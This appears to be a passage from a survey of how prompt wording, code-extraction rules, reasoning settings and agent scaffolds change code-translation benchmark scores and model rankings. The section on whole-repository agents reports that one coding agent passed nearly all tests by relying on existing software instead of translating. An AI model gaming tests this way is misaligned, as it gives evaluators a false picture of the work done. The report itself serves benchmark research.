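For Dolphin-Mistral, the role and output rules added 4.5 points, or about 190 more correct programs out of 4,140. Mistral gained only half a point from the same change. The formatting example also gave Mistral and Mixtral a small gain, but Dolphin-Phi-2, the smallest model, lost more than a third of its successes. The researchers suggest that long instructions may confuse small models. Differences of around a point are uncertain because the results come from single answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

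A role and a set of output rules contain no information about the program to be translated, but the rules describe what the evaluator will accept. The gain could come from better translations or from answers that are easier to extract, and the pass rates alone don't show which.

Aljagthami and colleagues found that all four models scored higher with detailed prompts than with concise ones. Their concise prompt asks for a translation from one language to another. The detailed prompt lists ten requirements, including keeping the logic, variable names and comments, adding the necessary imports, and giving identical outputs for identical inputs. It also supplies the programs in one table and asks for the translations in another, so the two prompts differ in layout as well as instructions.

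Several of these requirements would raise a similarity score without changing how the program behaves. For example, keeping variable names and comments would raise the score if the reference has the same ones. The result is based only on CodeBLEU and BLEU, so it doesn't show that detailed instructions produce more working programs.

Worked examples can have the same effect, as they did for GPT-4 in *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2023). Shin, Tang and colleagues compared a basic request with two prompts that contained examples, on the same 1,000 CodeXGLUE pairs that He and colleagues used. Exact match is the share of translations identical to the reference.

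| Prompt | Java to C#: BLEU | Java to C#: exact match | C# to Java: BLEU | C# to Java: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 55.3 | 5.5% | 63.1 | 20.2% |
| Three similar examples | 80.7 | 34.1% | 84.1 | 50.2% |
| Five chosen examples | 80.6 | 34.3% | 81.3 | 49.2% |

The 25-point BLEU gain from three examples may overstate how much the translation improved. Shin and colleagues attribute the basic request's low exact-match score mainly to two C# keywords. C# requires `virtual` on a method that a subclass may replace and `override` on the replacement, while Java requires no keyword for either. One or the other appears in 647 of the 1,000 C# references, but with the basic request GPT-4 wrote `override` in only 48 programs and `virtual` in none. The examples showed that the expected answers used these keywords.

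The keywords matter in a larger program where one class extends another, but a test that calls a single method and checks the result would usually pass without `virtual`. The same three examples might therefore barely change a pass rate. Shin and colleagues designed the five-example prompt to show the model more of the dataset's "quirks", such as C# code that refers to Java libraries. Those conventions help a model match this dataset but may be useless elsewhere.

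Shin and colleagues also had 37 students and professional programmers work with GPT-4 in conversation, assigning each person two of three coding tasks. In the translation task, participants most often added a specific instruction, such as which data type to use or which imports to remove. The researchers report that conversation improved translation by 16.1 BLEU points over the automated prompts. Participants could inspect each answer and ask again for up to five minutes, so the gain reflects human feedback and repeated attempts as well as the added hints.

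## Scoring the same answers in different ways

An evaluator can keep a model's saved answers fixed and change only the rule for extracting the program from them, so any difference in score comes from that rule. When Macedo and colleagues did this with eleven open models, one model's share of correct translations rose from 0% to 43%. A difference that large can easily hide the effect of a prompt or be mistaken for one.

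### How a correct translation scores zero

Chat models often format their answers in Markdown, where a line of three backticks, called a fence, opens a block of code and another closes it. Every extraction rule involves a guess about where the fences and the prose will be. Suppose a model has correctly translated the largest-divisor function from Python into Java. The translation still fails if the answer doesn't have the layout that the rule expects:

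| The model's answer | Extraction rule | What reaches the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence, then the program | Use the whole answer | English text, which is a syntax error |
| The program between two fences | Use the whole answer | The program and two lines of backticks |
| The program with a closing fence but no opening one | Take the text between two fences | Nothing |
| An explanation that quotes the Python loop in one block, then the program in another | Take the first block | A line of Python |
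| The program in one block, then an example of its use in another | Take the last block | The example without the program |
| The program in a public class called `Divisor` | Save it as `Main.java` | A class whose name doesn't match its file, which Java rejects |

The software in *CodeTransBenchmark* renames the main class to match the file, which prevents failures caused by a mismatched name. If the prompt never mentioned a class name, such a failure is not evidence about the quality of the translation. Some evaluators may still object to the renaming because it changes the model's answer.

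JSON can also cause scoring problems, because a program has to fit inside a quoted string, with a code such as `\n` for each line break. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of Python programming tasks, found that models sometimes escape these codes twice, and that pass rates fall to nearly zero unless the scoring software corrects for this.

Recent models still misplace code fences. *LatentMD* (2026) tested nine models on prompts that ask for nested code blocks or raw Markdown. The share of answers with a misplaced block boundary ranged from 11% when the prompt asked for a tutorial on code blocks to 56% when it asked for a document that displays Markdown source. Ordinary translation requests rarely need nested blocks, so their failure rates are probably lower.

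Evaluators commonly count code they can't extract as the model's mistake. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), for example, the software removes code fences and prose from each answer and records anything that still doesn't parse as a syntax failure. These failures can include faulty programs and good programs that the software extracted incorrectly.

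### Why explanations raise the risk

A prompt that asks for an explanation guarantees prose in the answer and makes quoted fragments of code more likely. It therefore changes how often extraction works as well as, perhaps, how often the translation is right. The measured score is the product of two shares:

measured score = share of answers extracted properly × share of those that are correct

Evaluators usually want to know the second factor. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, short explanations raised GPT-3.5's average from 62.5% to 68.1%. If an extraction rule had lost about 8% of the correct programs that followed an explanation and none of those written without one, the two scores would have been equal. A rule that lost more would have made explanations look harmful.

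Even two direct prompts can produce answers with very different layouts. Macedo and colleagues compared a minimal prompt, which ends with the name of the target language and the word "Code:", with a longer one that describes the model as a skilled developer and tells it to respond with code only. In samples they classified by hand, about 60% of answers to the minimal prompt contained only code, compared with 26% for the longer prompt.

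The models added text to 59% of their answers to the longer prompt, even though it told them to return only code, but to only 33% of their answers to the minimal prompt, which contained no such instruction. The minimal prompt ends where the program should begin, which may have led the models to continue with code. Compiling the raw answers, with the added text included, would therefore favour the minimal prompt even if both prompts produced equally good programs.

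Training can change the layout too. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares a base model with two further-trained versions, only one of which was trained to correct errors. Both trained versions learned from their training data to write fences, while the base model never wrote any. On tasks from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, at most 2.9% of one trained version's programs passed with the fences left in. On the other tasks, the same version scored 69.9% and the base model 53.3%. Someone who ran only the HumanEval+ tasks without removing the fences could conclude that training had made the model much worse.

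### Eleven models and three scores

Macedo and colleagues used the longer prompt for their main test, with 3,820 translations per model. They first compiled each raw answer, then used a pattern to extract the code between two fences. The models always generated the most likely next token, so the scores before and after extraction are for the same answers.

For a third score, the researchers changed the prompt. The new version asked for the code inside a block and ended with an opening fence, so that the model only had to write the program and close the block. These are the shares of correct translations for five of the models and the average for all eleven:

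| Model | Raw answer | Same answer, code extracted | New prompt, code extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 18.51% | 0% | 38.12% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 5.18% | 13.17% | 34.06% |
| Magicoder-S-CL, 7 billion | 0% | 43.12% | 43.30% |
| Mixtral, 46.7 billion | 1.28% | 35.60% | 0% |
| WizardCoder Python, 34 billion | 0% | 15.42% | 43.85% |
| Average of all eleven | 4.92% | 20.98% | 31.92% |

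The paper's text at one point gives 35.74% as the average accuracy with the new prompt, but that figure is the share of programs that compiled with the old prompt and extraction.

A different model ranks first under each way of scoring. The 13-billion CodeLlama leads when the raw answers are compiled, Magicoder-S-CL when the pattern extracts the code, and WizardCoder 34B with the new prompt. CodeLlama's answers are identical in the first two columns, but it drops from first to last because it rarely used code fences, so the pattern found a block in only 0.68% of its answers.

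The average rises by 27 points from the first column to the last, and 16 of those points come from re-scoring alone. A rule that takes the code block if there is one and the whole answer otherwise would have gained more from the same answers. An answer that compiles as it stands almost never contains a pair of code fences, so the successes in the first two columns hardly overlap, and this rule would score about 26%, the sum of their averages.

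The new prompt accounts for the remaining 6 points, but it may not have improved the translations. Excluding Mixtral, the pattern found a block in about 50% of answers to the old prompt and 97% of answers to the new one. Of the answers with a block, about 40% were correct with the old prompt and 36% with the new. The extra answers may have involved harder programs, so this doesn't show that the new prompt made translation worse. Magicoder-S-CL is a cleaner comparison because the pattern found a block in 99% of its answers to each prompt. Its accuracy changed by only 0.18 points.

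Mixtral's results collapsed because the pattern extracted the wrong text. The new prompt had already opened a code block, but Mixtral often began with a sentence and then opened its own block. The pattern therefore extracted the sentence, which lay between the prompt's fence and Mixtral's first fence. It found a match in 60% of Mixtral's answers, but none of the extracted text compiled, so a high match rate doesn't prove that extraction works. Macedo and colleagues confirmed the problem by reading 350 of the answers, all of which had a layout that the pattern couldn't handle.

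All eleven models date from 2023, and newer ones may follow formatting instructions more reliably. An extended version of the study, *Output format biases in the evaluation of large language models* (2026), appeared in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*. Macedo and colleagues added five closed models to this version and found that their output formats varied too. They also found that format affects BLEU and two related measures of textual overlap, since an explanation adds words that the reference doesn't contain.

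### Four extraction rules for one prompt

The researchers behind *CodeTransBenchmark* held the prompt fixed and compared four extraction rules on eight models. The prompt was the direct one with a formatting example, and every rule received the same answers:

- The simplest rule removes the fences and keeps everything else.
- The next also removes text that begins with phrases from a fixed list, such as a typical introduction.
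- The third assumes that the model has continued the code block opened at the end of the prompt, and takes the contents of that block.
- The last, which the researchers call Flexible Extraction, repairs missing or nested fences by scoring each line as code or prose.

When code fences are missing or don't match, the software uses line scores to decide where the program begins and ends. A line gains a point for each programming keyword or operator, and for signs of code such as a final semicolon, brackets or indentation. It loses points for starting with a bullet or number, and 20 points for a phrase that typically opens an explanation. The fences count as neutral. The line `return total;` would earn one point for the keyword and one for the semicolon, while "Here is the translated code:" would score far below zero.

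| Model | Fences removed | Fences and phrases removed | Code block assumed | Flexible Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68% | 53.30% | 53.57% | 56.29% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43% | 26.02% | 25.25% | 27.53% |
| Mixtral | 15.61% | 21.52% | 5.40% | 23.14% |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 21.25% | 21.25% | 21.25% | 22.71% |
| Llama 3 | 11.25% | 17.41% | 0% | 17.91% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8.86% | 8.86% | 0% | 9.75% |
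| Mistral | 4.13% | 7.52% | 0.16% | 8.51% |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 | 1.93% | 2.76% | 2.98% | 3.77% |

Dolphin-Mixtral narrowly beats Codestral under the simplest rule, which only removes the fences, but Codestral leads by almost 29 points under Flexible Extraction. More than half of Codestral's correct translations came with some text around them, so the simplest rule didn't count them and failed to show that Codestral was the best model.

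The third rule gave the lowest scores on average because several models wrote a remark before the code instead of continuing the block. Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini scored zero for this reason, much as Mixtral had in the earlier study.

Flexible Extraction raised the average by 7.3 points over the simplest rule, from 13.9% to 21.2%. Codestral accounted for more than half of that increase, and the other seven models gained 3.7 points on average. Removing known phrases achieved 5.9 of the 7.3 points, and the more elaborate steps added the other 1.4. The researchers developed their method by studying the output of these same models, so a new model whose output follows different patterns might gain less from it or might need a longer list of phrases.

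### The case that prompt sensitivity is an artefact

If scoring rules can produce differences this large, they might also explain many reports that models are sensitive to prompt wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue this for question answering and mathematics in *Flaw or Artifact?* They suggest that models often give equivalent answers to differently worded prompts, and that rigid scoring accepts some and rejects others.

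To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers by the usual automatic methods where these existed, and then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without using a written answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates under the usual method. The standard deviation was 28 points under that method and 0.5 points with the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge.

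Newer models don't explain the improvement. For Llama 2, a model from 2023, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8.

The effect was weaker on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so their ranking still depended heavily on the template. Human annotators also judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some of the twelve prompts and wrong under others. Such changes can cancel out in an average, so a model's overall accuracy can stay steady while its answers to particular questions change.

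### How far the argument applies to code

Code-translation tests check what a program does, so two correct programs can look completely different and both pass. The tests therefore avoid the main weakness that Hua and colleagues describe. The most dramatic results in *Flaw or Artifact?* also come from comparing option probabilities, which tests that run code don't do.

The closest parallel is MATH, a set of competition problems. Its usual scoring software extracts the final answer and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the correct one, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count. Rankings were equally stable with this software and with the judge, at 0.96. A good equivalence check can therefore make scores stable without a judge. But the MATH templates differed only in their worked examples and in short labels such as "Problem" and "Solution", so this was a mild test of sensitivity to wording.

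In code translation, the rigid step is extracting the program from the model's answer, which happens before the tests run. If differences between prompts are an artefact of rigid scoring here too, prompts that differ only in wording or layout should score about the same once extraction accepts more answer formats. Prompts that change the information the model has or the steps it takes could still score differently.

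The prompt comparisons in *CodeTransBenchmark*, which used Flexible Extraction, mostly fit this. The formatting example made little difference for most models, but translating from a description alone still cut Dolphin-Mistral's score by almost half, since better extraction can't restore information the model never received. Extraction is also less likely to explain Dolphin-Mistral's gain from the role and output rules than the pass rates alone suggest.

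Scoring can also be rigid about a function's arguments. When GPT-3.5 was not given the target signature in Tang and colleagues' test, some of its Python functions failed because they left out the array-length argument. No extraction rule would make them pass. Whether they count as wrong depends on whether the task includes keeping the original argument list. Hua and colleagues' argument applies here too, because the tests enforced a requirement that the prompt never stated.

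Long, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systematically Evaluating and Mitigating Output Format Bias of LLMs*, distinguish between a model's performance when it follows the requested format and its performance regardless of format. Both measures can matter for code. A company that feeds answers straight into a compiler needs the right format, while a developer who copies the program out of a chat window can ignore a stray sentence.

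### Checking the failures by hand

Applying a second extraction rule to the same answers is an easy first check on whether extraction caused a low score. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports that only 33.10% of one model's programs had valid syntax when the software took the last code block in each answer, compared with 99.60% for the base model. Accepting an answer if any of its blocks was valid gave 33.12%, so the choice of block didn't explain the low score. The researchers also sorted the errors and found an extra closing bracket in 98.6% of the failures, which confirmed that the model was writing broken code.

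Two rules can share a blind spot, however, and both of these looked for fences. Reading a sample of the failures avoids the problem. It requires the complete answers, which the researchers behind *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) kept alongside the extracted programs when they tested open models on LeetCode problems. An evaluator can then proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of failed answers for each model and prompt, including programs that ran but gave the wrong output. An example of use that the software mistook for the program may run without an error.
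2. Hide which prompt produced each answer, as far as the text allows.
3. Copy the translated program out by hand without changing anything inside it, and run the original tests.
4. Count the programs that now pass. Keep a separate count of those that pass only after a change of class name or argument list.

The third step matters because code that looks right may still be wrong. Macedo and colleagues read 350 answers from each of three models that had scored zero and found that none of the answers had a usable format, but reading alone didn't show how many contained a correct program.

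Reading also reveals answers with no program at all, like those that GPT-4 gave to the JSON prompt, and these remain failures.

If c of the m sampled failures pass after hand extraction, and S is the original score as a fraction, then

corrected score = S + (1 − S) × c/m

Suppose an explaining prompt scores 40%, and 10 of 100 sampled failures contain a correct program. The corrected score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 46%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 50% at this sample size. If a direct prompt scores 45% and 1 of its 100 sampled failures contains a correct program, its corrected score is 45.6%, so extraction errors would account for its original 5-point lead.

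## Models that reason before answering without being asked

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, write out intermediate steps before they answer, even if the prompt asks only for a translation. An evaluator who compares a direct prompt with an explain-then-translate prompt therefore learns only whether a further description helps, because the model works through the program in words under both prompts.

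### What a direct prompt now produces

In *Playing Psychic* (2026), a study on predicting when reasoning models will succeed at coding tasks, the translation prompt for QwQ is a single sentence asking for the code in another language. The prompt for DeepSeek-R1 adds a persona that wrongly identifies the model as DeepSeek Coder and limits it to questions about computer science. Neither prompt asks for an explanation.

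*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) found that when two DeepSeek-R1 models reason about a translation task, they match parts of the source program to their equivalents in the target language before writing any code. This is similar to the line-by-line explanations that Tang and colleagues had to request from GPT-3.5.

Token counts show how much a model can write without being asked. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, compared GPT-4o, which doesn't reason unprompted, with o1-mini, which does. These are the average numbers of tokens for translating a function from Java to Python:

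| Prompt | GPT-4o, answer | o1-mini, hidden reasoning | o1-mini, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 108 | 402 | 122 |
| Summary, then translation | 259 | 669 | 295 |

With the direct prompt, o1-mini wrote 524 tokens in total, about twice as many as GPT-4o wrote when asked for a summary. Asking o1-mini for a summary changed its visible answer and also made its hidden reasoning two-thirds longer.

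Many models also have a setting that turns reasoning on or off or limits its length. This setting now largely controls how much the model writes before the code, which evaluators used to control by prompting for an explanation. The setting isn't part of the prompt, so two evaluators could publish identical prompts and still have tested the model under quite different conditions.

### GPT-4o and o1-mini on the same programs

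Wang and colleagues tested translation in both directions between Java and Python, using 568 functions from a cleaned version of the TransCoder set. They ran every method three times and averaged the results. They defined computational accuracy as the share of test cases passed, which is more lenient than requiring a program to pass all its tests.

Besides direct and summarizing prompts, they tried two methods that repair faulty programs. UniTrans has the model write its own test cases, puts them in the prompt and then uses them to find errors. The other method, from the earlier study *Lost in Translation*, repairs programs using the benchmark's tests.

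| Method | Java to Python, GPT-4o | Java to Python, o1-mini | Python to Java, GPT-4o | Python to Java, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94.7% | 94.3% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Direct, one worked example | 94.4% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 80.3% |
| Summary, then translation | 94.1% | 94.3% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Model's own tests in the prompt | 94.1% | 90.0% | 78.3% | 54.8% |
| The same, with repair | 94.9% | 90.8% | 81.7% | 68.2% |
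| Repair with the benchmark's tests | 97.1% | 97.8% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Asking for a summary made no difference to o1-mini's score on Java-to-Python translation, and GPT-4o didn't benefit either. Both models scored above 94% without the summary, so neither had much room to improve. The result fits the idea that a reasoning model doesn't benefit from a requested explanation, but it can't show whether o1-mini's built-in reasoning had replaced the explanation.

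GPT-4o's score of zero from Python to Java is a format failure. The tests expected a single function, but the models often returned a whole Java class. One worked example fixed most of these answers. The summarizing prompt, which Wang and colleagues list as having no examples, also raised GPT-4o's score to 66.0% but left o1-mini's at 9.9%. GPT-4o therefore leads o1-mini by 56 points with that prompt but trails it by almost 3 with one example.

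Reasoning didn't protect o1-mini from bad information in the prompt. Adding test cases written by the model lowered its score by 5.4 points from Java to Python and by 25.5 points from Python to Java, compared with the one-example prompt. GPT-4o's scores changed by less than a point. Wang and colleagues checked the generated tests by hand and found that some misrepresented the original program. They suspect that o1-mini reasoned from wrong tests to wrong translations. Its tests may also have been worse than GPT-4o's, and some of the loss in Java may again be due to format.

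The best results from Java to Python came from repairing the code with the benchmark's tests, but the same tests were then used to score it. Without the repair step, this method scored 94.2% with GPT-4o and 95.6% with o1-mini, about the same as a direct prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback from running the code matters and that prompt wording hardly does. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is too broad, since a single example raised GPT-4o's score from 0% to 77.6%.

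### Other tests of prompts and reasoning

In *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) tested 14 prompting techniques on four models, one of which, o3-mini, is a reasoning model. To reduce the influence of wording, they wrote ten versions of each prompt. On 378 code-translation tasks, including solved examples similar to the task worked best for all four models. This technique averaged 42.1 on CodeBLEU, compared with 30.2 for a basic request and 13.4 for a prompt that has the model explore several lines of reasoning.

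These scores don't measure how many programs worked. Similar examples can teach a model the style of the reference translations, as Shin and colleagues found with GPT-4. Santana Junior and colleagues also scored the entire response whenever a model left out the markers they had requested around the code. Any reasoning in such a response would lower its score, which may partly explain why the prompt that asks for the most reasoning scored very low.

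More examples aren't always better. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) gave three Gemini Flash models (versions 1.5 and 2.0) between 0 and 625 randomly chosen examples, producing 90,000 translations. Their Pass@1 is only the share of programs that compiled. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose from 53.8% with no examples to 61.8% with 25, then fell. The share of fully correct translations was also below its peak when the prompt had 125 or more examples. The study didn't vary reasoning.

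A cleaner way to measure the effect of unprompted reasoning is to turn it off in the same model and keep the prompt the same. Two studies did this for tasks other than code translation:

- *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) tested translation from English into ten other human languages. Quality was about the same with and without reasoning, and slightly better without it on one of the two measures.
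- *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested tasks that involve individual characters. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when the prompt had one example.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and found that prompts for step-by-step solutions still improved results in most cases. In some cases, these prompts also cut the number of times a model stopped to reconsider by about 90%. A request to reason may therefore help by keeping a model's existing reasoning focused, and a request to explain a program could conceivably do the same in code translation. The o1-mini results are the closest test of that idea, but they leave little room for a gain to appear.

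### Scores near the ceiling

The problem of limited room has grown as models have improved. The translation test by Gao and colleagues combines problems from PolyHumanEval and the practice site GeeksforGeeks. Here are five of their 26 models:

| Model | Pass rate | Most that a better prompt could add |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.5% | 33.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 17.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 10.8 points |
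| o3-mini | 92.8% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 2.1 points |

Reasoning models tended to score higher, but not always. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 81.0%, slightly below GPT-4o and almost 12 points below the older o3-mini.

A model that scores 60% can gain up to 40 points from a better prompt, while one that scores 97% can gain only 3. This ceiling effect makes equally useful prompts look very different. A prompt that prevents half of a model's failures raises a score of 60% to 80%, but a score of 97% only to 98.5%. Comparing failure rates avoids this distortion, since the failure rate halves in both cases.

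Even then, a small test set may produce too few failures to show whether one prompt is better than another. Suppose a model answers each of the 164 PolyHumanEval problems once and gets 159 right, or 97%, and a new prompt fixes all five failures without causing new ones. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the five changes would be equally likely to favor either prompt, so the chance of all five favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. Even a perfect score would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Some of the remaining failures may also come from faulty tests, which no prompt can fix.

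A small gap between prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust when its scores are near the ceiling, because the ceiling limits gains but not losses. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues had models predict the output of programs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.1% and Qwen3-235B 97.6%. When the researchers added misleading comments to the programs, DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 2.5% and Qwen3-235B's by 27.6%. Reasoning models generally lost less than other models in this test, but the researchers could not have identified the fragile ones from their original scores.

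### Agents that translate whole repositories

Whole software projects (repositories) are harder to translate than single functions and leave more room for scores to differ. The model usually works through a coding agent, software that lets it read files and error messages, run commands and try again. The agent adds its own instructions and controls how much of the project the model can see at once. These design choices are a new form of prompt framing and can change a score as much as the choice of model does.

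In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 21 repositories. Each model ran in its developer's own agent (Claude Code or Codex CLI) and in OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with both. The agents could not see the tests, which checked only the finished program's behaviour.

| Model | Developer's own agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.2% | 42.0% |
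| GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 43.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 leads by almost 18 points when each model runs in its developer's agent, but GPT-5.2 leads by 1 point when both run in OpenCode.

Each agent ran only once on each repository, and each repository counts for almost 5 points of the average, so a single bug can change an agent's average by several points. On tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 3.6% in OpenCode, where an off-by-one error broke nearly every test. This repository accounts for about 4 of the 6 points between the two agents' averages.

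Further attempts can fix such bugs. In an earlier experiment with ten repositories, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code five times, each time starting from the previous result. The average score rose from 66.6% to 77.6%, and the score on tokei rose from 7.6% to 96.4%.

Instructions still matter. With an early prompt that didn't rule out shortcuts, Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests on ten repositories, but only three of its programs were real translations, and the others relied on existing software. In the final prompt, Li and colleagues forbade this and told agents that an honest partial translation is worth more than a shortcut that passes every test. The new wording ended the shortcuts, but it might also have encouraged agents to stop early, which they often did on large projects. The researchers didn't test this.

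Average scores fell from 91.3% on repositories with fewer than 10,000 lines to 15.3% on those with more than 50,000. Both models date from late 2025, so these figures don't show how well newer ones handle large projects.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RepoZero*, compared two agents on more models. Their task is closer to translation from a description alone, because the agents receive a specification of the project's functions and four example tests instead of the source code. These are the results for rebuilding Python projects in JavaScript:

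| Model | OpenHands | Mini-SWE-Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 51.5% | 54.7% | +3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.3% | 33.8% | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0% | 44.2% | +15.2 |
| GLM-5 | 27.5% | 45.5% | +18.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 43.8% | +17.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.7% | 30.6% | +7.9 |
| Ernie-5.0 | 19.5% | 20.8% | +1.3 |

Kimi-K2.5 ranks second with OpenHands and fifth with Mini-SWE-Agent. The scores have standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, so chance may explain the smallest differences but not those of 15 points or more. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to better management of what the model sees. The version of OpenHands they used offers little more than a command line, and programs written with it sometimes failed even the example tests in the prompt.

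Test feedback made up for much of the weaker agent's disadvantage. A second agent writes new tests, runs the original software to get the correct outputs and reports any errors. After two rounds of feedback, DeepSeek V3.1's score with OpenHands rose from 26.1% to 42.9%, almost matching its score with Mini-SWE-Agent and no feedback. With Mini-SWE-Agent, the same two rounds raised its score less, from 43.8% to 52.1%.

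*ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest spread in results, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet used throughout. Its system divides the work among four agents that analyse the project, plan the translation, write it and check it. On 118 projects, its translations passed 86.5% of the tests, compared with 25.3% and 24.1% for two simpler agents. Removing only the checking agent lowered the pass rate by 30.3 points.

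The size of such gaps depends on how the researchers count successes. They also compared their system with four earlier ones, again using the same model. Across the three sets of projects where they could also test individual functions, their system passed 93% of the project tests and the earlier systems passed 28%, a gap of 65 points. When they tested each function separately, the figures were 97.8% and 66.9%, a gap of about 31 points. One faulty function can cause every test that depends on it to fail, so a mostly correct translation can score very low on project tests.

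## Why an uncontrolled prompt can mislead a comparison of models

In a test by Tao and colleagues, adding two worked examples to the prompt moved a model from last place to first. They compared CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on translating the 164 PolyHumanEval programs from Python into 13 other languages. Every prompt contained the target signature, and only the number of examples changed.

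| Model | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 60.3% | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 63.5% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 51.0% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

A team that tested only without examples would reject the 34-billion-parameter model, the largest of the three, although it beats the other two once the prompt contains one example. In the opposite direction, from the other languages into Python, it also came last without examples, at 67.7%. With two examples it scored 84.3% and came second, behind the 13-billion-parameter model at 86.2%.

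Tao and colleagues report the size of this gain but don't explain the low starting score. All three are base models, which are trained to continue text rather than to follow instructions, so the largest may often have failed to write a usable function unless the prompt included an example of one. The paper gives the 13-billion model's 63.5% for a different prompt as well, so that figure may be an error, but the 7-billion model still scores higher than the 34-billion one when the prompt has no examples.

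Tai and colleagues found a similar reversal. StarCoder led their main model by 8 points with a direct prompt but trailed it by 4 when both models described the program first.

The models in each of these comparisons received the same prompt, but that doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a change of prompt can help one model more than another. Statisticians call this an interaction. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the scores of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models by almost the same amount, and the gap between them was 3.2 points both with and without the examples. The 34-billion-parameter model gained 22 points, so its rank depended on the prompt.

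### Three quantities called a score

Let S(m, p) be the share of tasks that model m translates correctly with prompt p. A published score may be an estimate of any of these:

- **Fixed-prompt score:** S(m, p₀), where p₀ is one prompt that the evaluator chose.
- **Mean score:** (S(m, p₁) + S(m, p₂) + … + S(m, pᵥ)) / v, the average over a set of v prompts.
- **Best score:** the highest of S(m, p₁), S(m, p₂), …, S(m, pᵥ), after trying the whole set.

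A company whose software always sends the same prompt needs the fixed-prompt score for that prompt. The mean score better predicts how a model will serve people who write their own prompts, provided the tested prompts resemble theirs. A developer who plans to test several prompts and keep the best one needs the best score. So does an evaluator trying to find the most a model can do, a process researchers call elicitation.

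Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend the mean to companies presenting a new model and the best score to developers building one particular application. Treating the three CodeLlama prompts as the whole set shows how much the choice matters:

| Model | Fixed prompt, no examples | Mean of three prompts | Best of three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 60.3% | 62.5% | 63.7% |
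| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 63.5% | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 51.0% | 64.6% | 73.2% |

The 13-billion-parameter model has the highest score on the fixed prompt and, by a small margin, the highest mean across prompts. When each model is scored on its best prompt, the 34-billion-parameter model leads by 6 points. The means also depend on which prompts are included, and dropping the prompt without examples would give the 34-billion-parameter model the highest mean by a wide margin.

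### The argument over a common prompt

Evaluators usually give every model the same prompt. Anyone can then repeat the test, every model receives the same information, and nobody can favour a model by working harder on its prompt. *CodeTransBenchmark* used one fixed prompt in its main experiment to keep the choice of prompt from confounding the comparison between models.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, argue that using one fixed prompt can confound a comparison of models. They changed only details such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters, and found that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so any single format favours some models by accident.

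Later studies of other tasks found the same weak relationship. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tested 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found that no templates were consistently best across the models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had six models judge the quality of research using 58 prompts. For almost all pairs of models, a prompt's strength with one model was only weakly related to its strength with the other.

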